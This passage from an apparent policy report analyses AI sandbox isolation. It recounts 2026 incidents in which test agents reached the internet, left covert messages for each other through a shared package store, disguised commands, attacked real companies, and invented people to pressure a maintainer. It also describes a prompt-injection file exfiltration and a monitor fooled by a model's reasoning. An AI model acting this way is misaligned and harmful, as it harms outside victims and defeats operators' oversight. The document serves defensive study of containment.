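A proof can also succeed because the policy applies to nothing. One of the two example agents did not fit the template that the Claude models used to write its policy. In one version of the procedure, the models left a template field empty. The corresponding safety rule therefore restricted nothing and was automatically true, just as every file in an empty list is inside the workspace. The specification still passed three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney discovered this themselves and propose another check to catch it. Until such a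 check exists, someone has to read the policy and confirm that it covers the actions that matter.

### How Anthropic combines its layers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three products with different boundaries and compares their costs and risks, but doesn't give any of them an overall score.

| Product | Boundary | Overhead | Relies on the user's judgement | What the agent can reach |
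|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | No | Files in the container |
| Claude Code | Restrictions enforced by the user's operating system | Low | Yes | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Starting a full virtual machine | No | The folder the user shares |

Claude Code is for programmers, who can usually judge whether a command is dangerous. But users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its workspace and blocks the network by default, which reduced the requests by 84%. Cowork is for people who may not understand the commands, so Anthropic gave it a stricter boundary.

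Anthropic also trains its models to resist malicious instructions, but it doesn't treat this as a hard limit. In one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The same model would therefore pass or fail a standard with a 1% maximum depending on how many attempts the tester made. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. According to Anthropic, only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped this, because the instructions came from the user and looked like an ordinary request.

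Such limits can also fail while working as designed. Cowork can't run without Anthropic's own service, so its allowlist has to include that service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the service. The agent did not bypass the network control, so an assessor using the taxonomy could have given that layer a 2 or 3. A proof that the agent contacted only approved addresses would also have been correct. Anthropic now also checks that each request to the service belongs to the user's own session.

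A filter that Anthropic had built itself failed, while the widely used isolation software underneath had been dependable. Combining layers often requires such custom parts, and taking the higher score at each layer ignores any weaknesses they add.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Many companies run security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. For these companies, moving an agent into the virtual machine improves compute isolation but can make an attack in progress harder to notice.

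## Isolation failures in AI security tests in 2026

A score or proof describes a sandbox as its designers understand it. In several security tests in 2026, the real environment differed from that understanding, and AI agents attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off the models' usual safety filters, so the isolation of the test environment was the main protection for outsiders.

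The tests were inadequately protected for three different reasons. At the testing company Irregular, a configuration error left test machines connected to the internet. At OpenAI, agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they had permission to use. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and never claimed to isolate them from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes the error at Irregular from the deliberate access at AISI.

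### The open connection at Irregular

AI developers use the company Irregular to test how well their models can hack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions for these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a working connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the machines were online.

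In four runs of one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public repository of Python packages. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

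The earliest of these attacks was in April, but Anthropic did not look for them until after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing old transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything.

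In August, Anthropic discovered that its review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, again because an invented target had a real company's domain name. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another affected developer. An Irregular spokesperson described the incidents to The Record as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems the company found to internet access controls.

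### The flawed package store at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each of its agents in a separate container and controlled the container's network access separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection. Many tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let agents use Artifactory, a package store on its own network that obtained software from the internet for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI also intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

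The package store undermined both kinds of isolation. All the agents shared one login to it, which let them leave messages for agents in other sandboxes without exploiting any flaw. The store also had several previously unknown flaws that let agents reach the internet. The table shows what OpenAI noticed at the time, according to its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
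|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in the package store | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert, traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
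| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, having already taken control of it | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The table supports this. The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this in early July.

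Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, but while investigating it, OpenAI found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced, which connected the two cases. By then, the agents had had internet access for twelve days.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The team had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material, including about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised a command as a different one, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders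 and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two companies are referring to different records.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

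In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

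Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. AISI still wants realistic tests, but it is building finer network controls and will require testers to justify internet access each time. Test designers who follow this approach would have to decide which parts of the internet each exercise needs. For many exercises, access to a list of sites for downloading tools might be enough.

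### Three cases in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found three cases, or one per 47,002 runs. The attacks on the first company came from four runs, so six runs in total led to a break-in, or one in 23,501.

The fourth case, a single run from January, was not among the 141,006 runs, so including it would increase both the number examined and the number of attacks. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The tests at Irregular were no safer than before, but the rate fell to seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, because the wider search included training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking.

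These figures don't measure how often isolation was missing. Anthropic counted a case only when a model reached the internet and then broke into somebody's systems. If a machine had an open connection that the agent never used, isolation was still missing, but the run wasn't counted. An isolation standard would need the share of runs that had an open connection, out of all runs that should have had none.

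### The rule of three

Suppose a tester finds no failures in *n* runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule of three finds the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

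A claim that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 fails requires about 30,000 clean runs (exactly 29,956), and a claim of fewer than 1 in a million requires about 3 million. The invented standard that allowed no escapes in 300 attempts follows the same rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

If Anthropic had found no cases in its 141,006 runs, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper limit of 3/141,006, or 1 in 47,002. By coincidence, this equals the rate Anthropic observed with three cases. The true rate could be higher than the observed one, so the 95% upper limit for three cases is about 7.75/141,006, or 1 in 18,000. For the six runs, it is about 11.8/141,006, or 1 in 12,000. These limits assume that the runs are independent.

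### Why the runs were not independent

When many runs share a configuration, one error can affect all of them. Suppose a tester carries out 30,000 clean runs, 300 in each of 100 environments, and any configuration error would affect all 300 runs in an environment. The tester has then checked only 100 configurations. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100 for the share of environments with an error that agents would exploit, which is 300 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 independent runs.

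If the 100 environments are copies of one template, the tester has checked only one configuration. The exact equation for *n* = 1 gives an upper limit of 95%, so the 30,000 clean runs are almost no evidence about how often such templates contain errors. One partner built the environments in all of Anthropic's cases, and models from OpenAI and Meta were exposed to the internet at the same partner. Another thousand runs there could have produced more attacks but would have added little evidence about isolation at other testers.

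A shared error can also remain hidden. Suppose that every sandbox has an open connection, but only one agent in 20,000 misuses it. The chance that 30,000 runs are all clean is then about 22%, even though none of the sandboxes was isolated. The next model might misuse the same connection in one run in a hundred. The clean runs would show only that the old model rarely used the connection, but the tester might mistake them for evidence that no connection existed.

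The runs at OpenAI affected each other directly, because an agent that discovered something useful could tell the others. METR estimates that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. Counting these as 700 separate failures would greatly exaggerate the number of escape routes, but treating them as one would hide how many agents were willing to take part once another had found a way out.

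### Comparing AISI's rate with Anthropic's

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 (8.2%) is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. Most of this difference probably comes from the test conditions and from what each organisation counted. All of AISI's runs had internet access, whereas Anthropic reviewed a wide range of tests, most of which it had designed to run offline. AISI also counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded. The most serious attempts failed, so few or none of its ten runs would meet Anthropic's definition of a case.

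Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7% for their combined rate, so the evidence does not show that they are safer than Sol.

The runs were not independent, although these percentages are calculated as if they were. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI observed similar behaviour in other runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the error is only part of the explanation.

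AISI's figure is a rough estimate of how often agents misbehave when a task is hard and the internet is open. Anthropic's figure also depends on how often the internet was open by mistake. An operator needs separate estimates of these two rates to predict the risk in a new test environment, because better configuration reduces only the second.

### Whether the sandboxes failed or were never in place

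OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". On this reading, sandboxing failed, and stronger agents need stronger sandboxes. Irregular, however, says its incidents did not involve a sandbox escape. Defense One (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing a "containment breach" at OpenAI but saying that Claude models had inadvertently received internet access. If the isolation was never properly in place, the incidents are not evidence that a correctly configured sandbox would have failed.

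The second reading clearly fits Irregular. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, and Claude did not have to defeat any control to reach the internet.

OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections, and the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get around them. The agents found another way out within two days of the rebuild, which is strong evidence that a working barrier failed against capable opponents. But the separation between agents was never properly in place. METR says the makers of the package store did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity apart, and OpenAI had given all the agents a shared login. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. It has since begun to isolate, restrict or replace such supporting services, in effect treating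 them as part of the boundary.

Anthropic first described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. It argued that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer study, it was no longer confident in that explanation. Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, it continued to take harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

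In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training can therefore reduce the harm from a missing boundary, but 30% is still too high for an operator to rely on the model alone. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

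### What numerical limits and live checks would have caught

The table applies two possible limits and one simple check to each event. The check is to try to reach an outside address from inside a running sandbox.

| Event | Cap of 100 GB a day on outgoing data | No connections to unlisted addresses | Attempt to connect from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Very unlikely to catch it | Would have caught it | Succeeds and reveals the error |
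| OpenAI | Very unlikely to catch it | Would have caught it only behind the package store | Fails, as OpenAI intended |
| AISI | Very unlikely to catch it | Not applicable, since AISI had allowed open access | Succeeds, as AISI intended |

A cap sized for model weights lets small files through, and even the largest file in OpenAI's account is 731 megabytes, less than 1% of the cap. AISI's monitoring raised the alarm because the data took an unusual route.

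The limit on connections is more useful. Irregular's environments effectively had such a limit already, because "no internet access" means zero outside connections. That limit did not need adjusting for a more capable model, but nobody measured whether the environments met it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet paths before the tests, or monitoring them in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An attempt to connect takes seconds, while the runs that led to attacks lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

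At OpenAI, a count of direct connections from the sandboxes would have stayed at zero while the agents used the internet through the package store. The store's own connections would also have needed a limit. Because the store had to obtain software from outside, that limit would have had to be zero connections to addresses not on an allowlist. After the rebuild, the first outside page that agents reached was a software project's public list of bugs. If the allowlist had contained only sources of software packages, that request would have broken the limit on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. The device enforcing the list would have to be separate from the store, since the agents had already taken control of the store. OpenAI is now adding independent firewalls and further controls so that a compromised service can't change its own network limits.

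A live check could have revealed the contact between agents even earlier. From at least mid-May, a tester could have found it by saving a file to the store from one sandbox and reading it from another, without knowing about any flaw. Unknown flaws are much harder to check for. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, so a simple test that day would probably have suggested that the repair had worked. OpenAI now plans to have its own models search for such flaws regularly, but those models could miss some.

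Checking the connection would have shown AISI nothing unexpected. Checking the exercise itself could have revealed the faulty instructions, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. To set a numerical limit, AISI would first have to decide which outside contacts the exercise needed. If it had allowed contact only with listed download sites, even the first contact with a software maintainer would have been a violation.

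Configurations also change after a check, and OpenAI points out that human error or several seemingly unrelated changes can then break a security guarantee. If checks are 90 days apart and an error is equally likely to appear at any time, it remains for an average of 45 days before the next check. With hourly checks, the average is 30 minutes. Even hourly checks might not have prevented all the damage at Irregular, because the malicious Python software was online for only about an hour.

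Time limits for responding would have had mixed results. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. On 27 June, staff investigated a real alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would probably have had to pause it, because they could not have dismissed the alert as false. Pausing by default would have mattered much more in that case than the exact length of the time limit.

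Such a rule still depends on a monitor that recognises the activity. OpenAI believes its current system, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

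AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but by then agents had been acting outside their scope for up to three days. A time limit that starts at the alert doesn't cover that period, so a standard would also have to limit the time between the first forbidden contact and the alert. A tester can measure this delay by deliberately making a forbidden contact without telling the people monitoring the system when it will happen.

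## Government guidance and safety cases

After the isolation failures of 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not refer only to machines that outperform humans. CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

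### Isolation in the October practices

The agencies recommend giving each agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Where possible, the agent should run on infrastructure that the operator discards after one use. An agent then can't leave files on the machine for the next one, though it could still leave them on a shared service, as agents did in OpenAI's package store. Network access should be limited to a strict allowlist and go through a monitored gateway. Operators should pay particular attention to the risk that an agent copies model weights or runs a model where nobody monitors it.

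Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. The agencies therefore recommend that people and AI systems try to break the controls before the operator relies on them. AI systems should do this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, so the operator needs a safe place to test the sandbox before knowing whether it works. The operator could test a copy of the sandbox on an air-gapped network.

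The agencies also want independent outside auditors to assess the controls, and senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts. According to National Law Review, one risk assessment can cover several runs. This saves work, but a model in training may be much more capable by the last run than at the first.

To detect escapes, operators can place canaries outside an agent's permitted area. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task would use, so any use of it suggests that an agent has crossed the boundary. Operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or is tampered with. Otherwise, an agent could gain time by disabling the monitor.

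Before restarting agents after an incident, the operator should rebuild the system from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. A replay tests only the route the agent took. At OpenAI, a replay of the first escape would probably not have revealed the different flaw that agents used after the package store was rebuilt.

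An incident during training is harder to handle because the model learns from what happens to it. If the developer penalises only the misbehaviour that a monitor detected, the model may learn to hide misbehaviour from the monitor. The agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions, without instruction, that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

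In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission.

"Without instruction" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The attack on Hugging Face meets this definition. The upload of a user's files from Claude Cowork would not, because the agent was following instructions that an outsider had hidden in a file. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for a fault in the model. It matters less for isolation, because a sandbox that lets an agent send out private files has the same weakness whether the agent or an attacker initiated the transfer.

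The near-miss category could improve statistics on isolation. Under the October definition, an operator could record a machine with an open connection as a near-miss even if no agent misused it, whereas Anthropic left such machines out of its review. But the agencies make near-miss reporting voluntary, and operators could interpret "significant" and "foreseeable" differently. One might record every open connection and another only those that an agent tried to use, so their rates would not be comparable.

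### What an auditor could check

National Law Review describes all ten practices without mentioning a numerical limit on isolation, and The Vanguard USA's summary contains none either. The practices therefore seem to let the operator decide the size of the allowlist, the permitted data rate and the time for stopping an agent. The Vanguard USA mentions one fixed number, but it is a reporting deadline rather than an isolation limit. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident.

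An auditor can still check several of the practices directly. They can confirm that network traffic passes through a gateway and test whether it blocks an address that is not on the allowlist. Checking whether the allowlist is strict enough is much harder, because the auditor has to judge whether the agent needs each address for its task.

National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. If so, they could have legal consequences without being mandatory. But a court would usually apply the benchmark after someone had been harmed, and an operator has to decide beforehand how short the list must be.

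TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for addressing the organisations that run agents but not those that agents attack. It also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other services. An operator could cut off the agent's machine and leave a valid token in use elsewhere. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop had raised a similar concern and wanted more attention to containment based on an agent's permissions and to cancelling its credentials.

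The article also shows why it matters how long victims keep their logs. Companies typically keep them for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. After four months, a company with a 90-day limit could have deleted the evidence.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The October practices concern agents and their test environments. In July 2026, NIST published a draft on the data centres that run the models, Special Publication 800-239, and accepted comments until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) begins with NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, the large shared machines that scientists use for simulations. It divides an AI data centre into the same four zones (computing, data storage, access and management), examines the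 differences in each, and lists the resulting threats and possible solutions.

The access zone connects the centre to the outside. In a scientific centre, it mainly serves authorised users and administrators, but in an AI data centre it also has to receive requests from customers' software, return the model's answers and let the storage system exchange data with outside sources. The zone that protects the model therefore carries far more legitimate traffic in which an attacker could hide.

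Several of the threats involve paths that an isolation test can miss. Most servers have a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It has its own network and works independently of the operating system, so a tester who tries to reach the internet from inside a sandbox learns nothing about this second network. When tenants use the same chip at different times, one tenant may also be able to read what the previous one left in the chip's memory if the system doesn't clear it between tasks.

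Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. This would protect model weights from a dishonest administrator. But it could also make it harder for the operator to see what an agent is doing, and they recommend extensive monitoring in the same draft. A standard would have to specify who may look inside the protected area: the operator, the model's owner or the customer.

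The draft sets no values for isolation. It mentions that some high-security centres can limit the rate of data through their gateways, but gives neither a rate nor a method for calculating one. It also mentions that protecting sensitive data sometimes requires an air gap, but doesn't define when. The draft claims that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit. A standard could use such a figure to set a deadline for security updates, but only if the unit were known.

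The draft's scope is also narrow. It leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a separate project, although it discusses some threats from suppliers and insiders. It describes how attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train one model together, but makes no recommendations specific to those links. By contrast, the SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between the enclaves that hold weights.

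Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards, and present their analysis as groundwork for such standards. NIST has already done similar work for high-performance computing, producing a threat analysis and then an overlay on its catalogue of security measures. If it does the same for AI data centres, the overlay would be the natural place for numerical limits such as an egress cap.

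Working in stages lets NIST publish the well-understood measures without waiting for agreement on the difficult ones. But companies are already building data centres, and some measures, such as shielding, are hard to add later. A first stage that identified the measures companies must choose before construction would help them more than one that covered every threat equally.

### Safety cases before training continues

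A safety case is an alternative to a general list of measures. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment. A developer might therefore have to make its argument long before any customer uses the model.

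On 28 September 2026, OpenAI similarly proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the added complexity of each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

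The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, the developer repeatedly uses checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. The developer also stores the agents' records where nobody can alter them, and uses a live monitor that can alert a person and pause the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model by staff or customers.

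OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and uses sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross other boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

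### An invented safety case for one sandbox

Suppose a developer wants to train a coding agent for another four weeks. Each copy of the agent works in a virtual machine without an internet connection and gets software from a read-only store on the same cluster. The developer claims that the chance of an agent reaching an outside computer and staying connected for more than a minute is at most 1 in 1,000 over the four weeks. The table sets out the argument.

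| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No open route leads out of the sandbox | Network records, and hourly attempts to connect from every sandbox, all of which failed | A successful attempt, or the discovery of a route that the attempts don't test |
| Agents are very unlikely to break out of the virtual machine or take over the store | The latest checkpoint attacked both for two weeks and failed | A newly discovered flaw, or success by a later checkpoint |
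| The monitor would cut off an escaped agent within a minute | Staff made 60 forbidden connections without warning, and the monitor cut off all of them in time | A missed connection, or evidence that an agent can deceive or disable the monitor |

The developer judges the chance of a break-out to be at most 2%. For the monitor, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share of connections that it misses. If there is no open route and the two failures are independent, the chance that an agent breaks out and the monitor misses it is at most

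0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The multiplication is the weakest step, because an agent skilled enough to break out may also know how to deceive the monitor. The 60 test connections came from staff who did not try to deceive it. In the worst case, the monitor misses every agent that breaks out, and the chance of an undetected breakout is 2%, twenty times the claimed limit. The 2% is itself a judgement, because even many failed attacks by one checkpoint cannot show what a more capable one would do.

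The system that the safety case covers also changes during the four weeks of training. The developer could repeat the attack every week with the newest checkpoint and stop the run if the attack succeeds, but the evidence would still be up to a week old. A checkpoint might also recognise the test and deliberately fail. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a run. Such a threshold would be a locally set limit within the safety case, and someone would have to justify its value too.

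New evidence needn't end the training run. If researchers publish a flaw in the virtual machine, the developer can patch it and repeat the attack, and the evidence about the monitor remains valid. If someone discovers that agents can write to the supposedly read-only store, much more of the argument fails, because agents could then share what they learn and the attack by separate agents would no longer represent what the whole group could do.

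### Comparing the three approaches

The table compares practice lists, fixed numerical limits and safety cases as ways to regulate a sandbox like this one.

| | Practice list | Fixed numerical limit | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of audit | Easy to see whether a measure exists, hard to judge its strength | Easy if the standard defines the measurement | Slow, and requires an expert with access to the evidence |
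| Fit to the system | Moderate, since the operator adapts general measures | Poor where systems differ widely | Potentially very good |
| Resistance to designing for the test | Low if the auditor only checks that measures exist | Low for anything outside the measurement | Better if a reviewer can demand new tests |
| Dependence on the developer's judgement | High | Low | Very high |

Under the October practices, an auditor could approve the hypothetical sandbox after confirming that it has a separate virtual machine, restricted network access and a monitor. The audit might take a day, but it could fail to detect that the monitor works badly. A fixed limit of zero outside connections would be just as quick to check and would leave less to argue about. A developer could still meet it by testing only the main network and not the servers' management network.

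The main advantage of a safety case over a fixed limit is that a reviewer could ask why the developer had not tested the management network, even though no rule mentions it. However, the reviewer has to think of the question. A developer in a hurry can also word the main claim to fit the available evidence. The invented claim, for instance, covers only agents that stay connected for more than a minute, but an agent could send out a password within a minute.

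The choice of reviewer therefore matters a great deal. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These reviewers can see confidential evidence, but they belong to the organisation that wants to continue the training run. The outside auditors recommended in the October practices would be more independent, but they would need similar access. They would also need to return regularly or receive live results because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI systems change continually.

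A standard could leave the safety argument to the developer but set the minimum evidence. Requiring 300 unannounced test connections instead of 60 would lower the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 1%, provided the monitor caught them all. The standard would also have to require that a recent model checkpoint make some of those connections and try to hide them, to test how well the monitor works against a capable agent.

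## Physical containment in reactors and laboratories, and how digital isolation differs

Since 1973, US regulators have limited how much air may leak out of a nuclear reactor building, and they prescribe the tests that check it. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes must also contain them, but they rely less on numerical limits and more on local judgement. Engineers in both fields have had decades to learn which limits matter and how often to repeat a test.

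### The leak rate of a reactor building

A water-cooled power reactor stands inside a containment, which is a strong, nearly airtight structure meant to hold radioactive material in if the cooling system breaks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to test it for leaks. The NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) defines the leak rate as the percentage of the original air, by weight, that escapes in 24 hours at a stated test pressure.

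The test pressure, *Pa*, is the highest pressure that engineers calculate the building would reach inside during a major loss of cooling water, the accident it must withstand. *La* is the maximum allowable leak rate at that pressure. Typical values are 0.1% a day for pressurised-water reactors, in which the cooling water stays liquid, and 1.0% a day for boiling-water reactors, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (2003).

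If a building loses a fraction *r* of its remaining air each day, the share that has escaped after *t* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

At 0.1% a day, the loss over ten days is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. At 1.0% a day, it is 9.6%. Real losses would probably be smaller, because the pressure would fall as the building cooled.

*La* varies from plant to plant, but the method for calculating it is the same. The calculation follows the NRC's rules on where reactors may stand (10 CFR Part 100), which limit the radiation dose that people nearby could receive in an accident. The value becomes part of the plant's licence, through its technical specifications, so the operator cannot relax it without the regulator's approval. In most of the AI cases, by contrast, the organisation that has to meet a locally set limit also chooses it.

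### Testing the whole building and its parts

The Type A test covers the whole building. The operator seals the containment, pumps in air, waits about four hours for conditions to settle and then measures how much air leaks out, usually over a day or less. At full test pressure, the leakage rate must be below 0.75 *La*, which leaves some room for deterioration before the next test.

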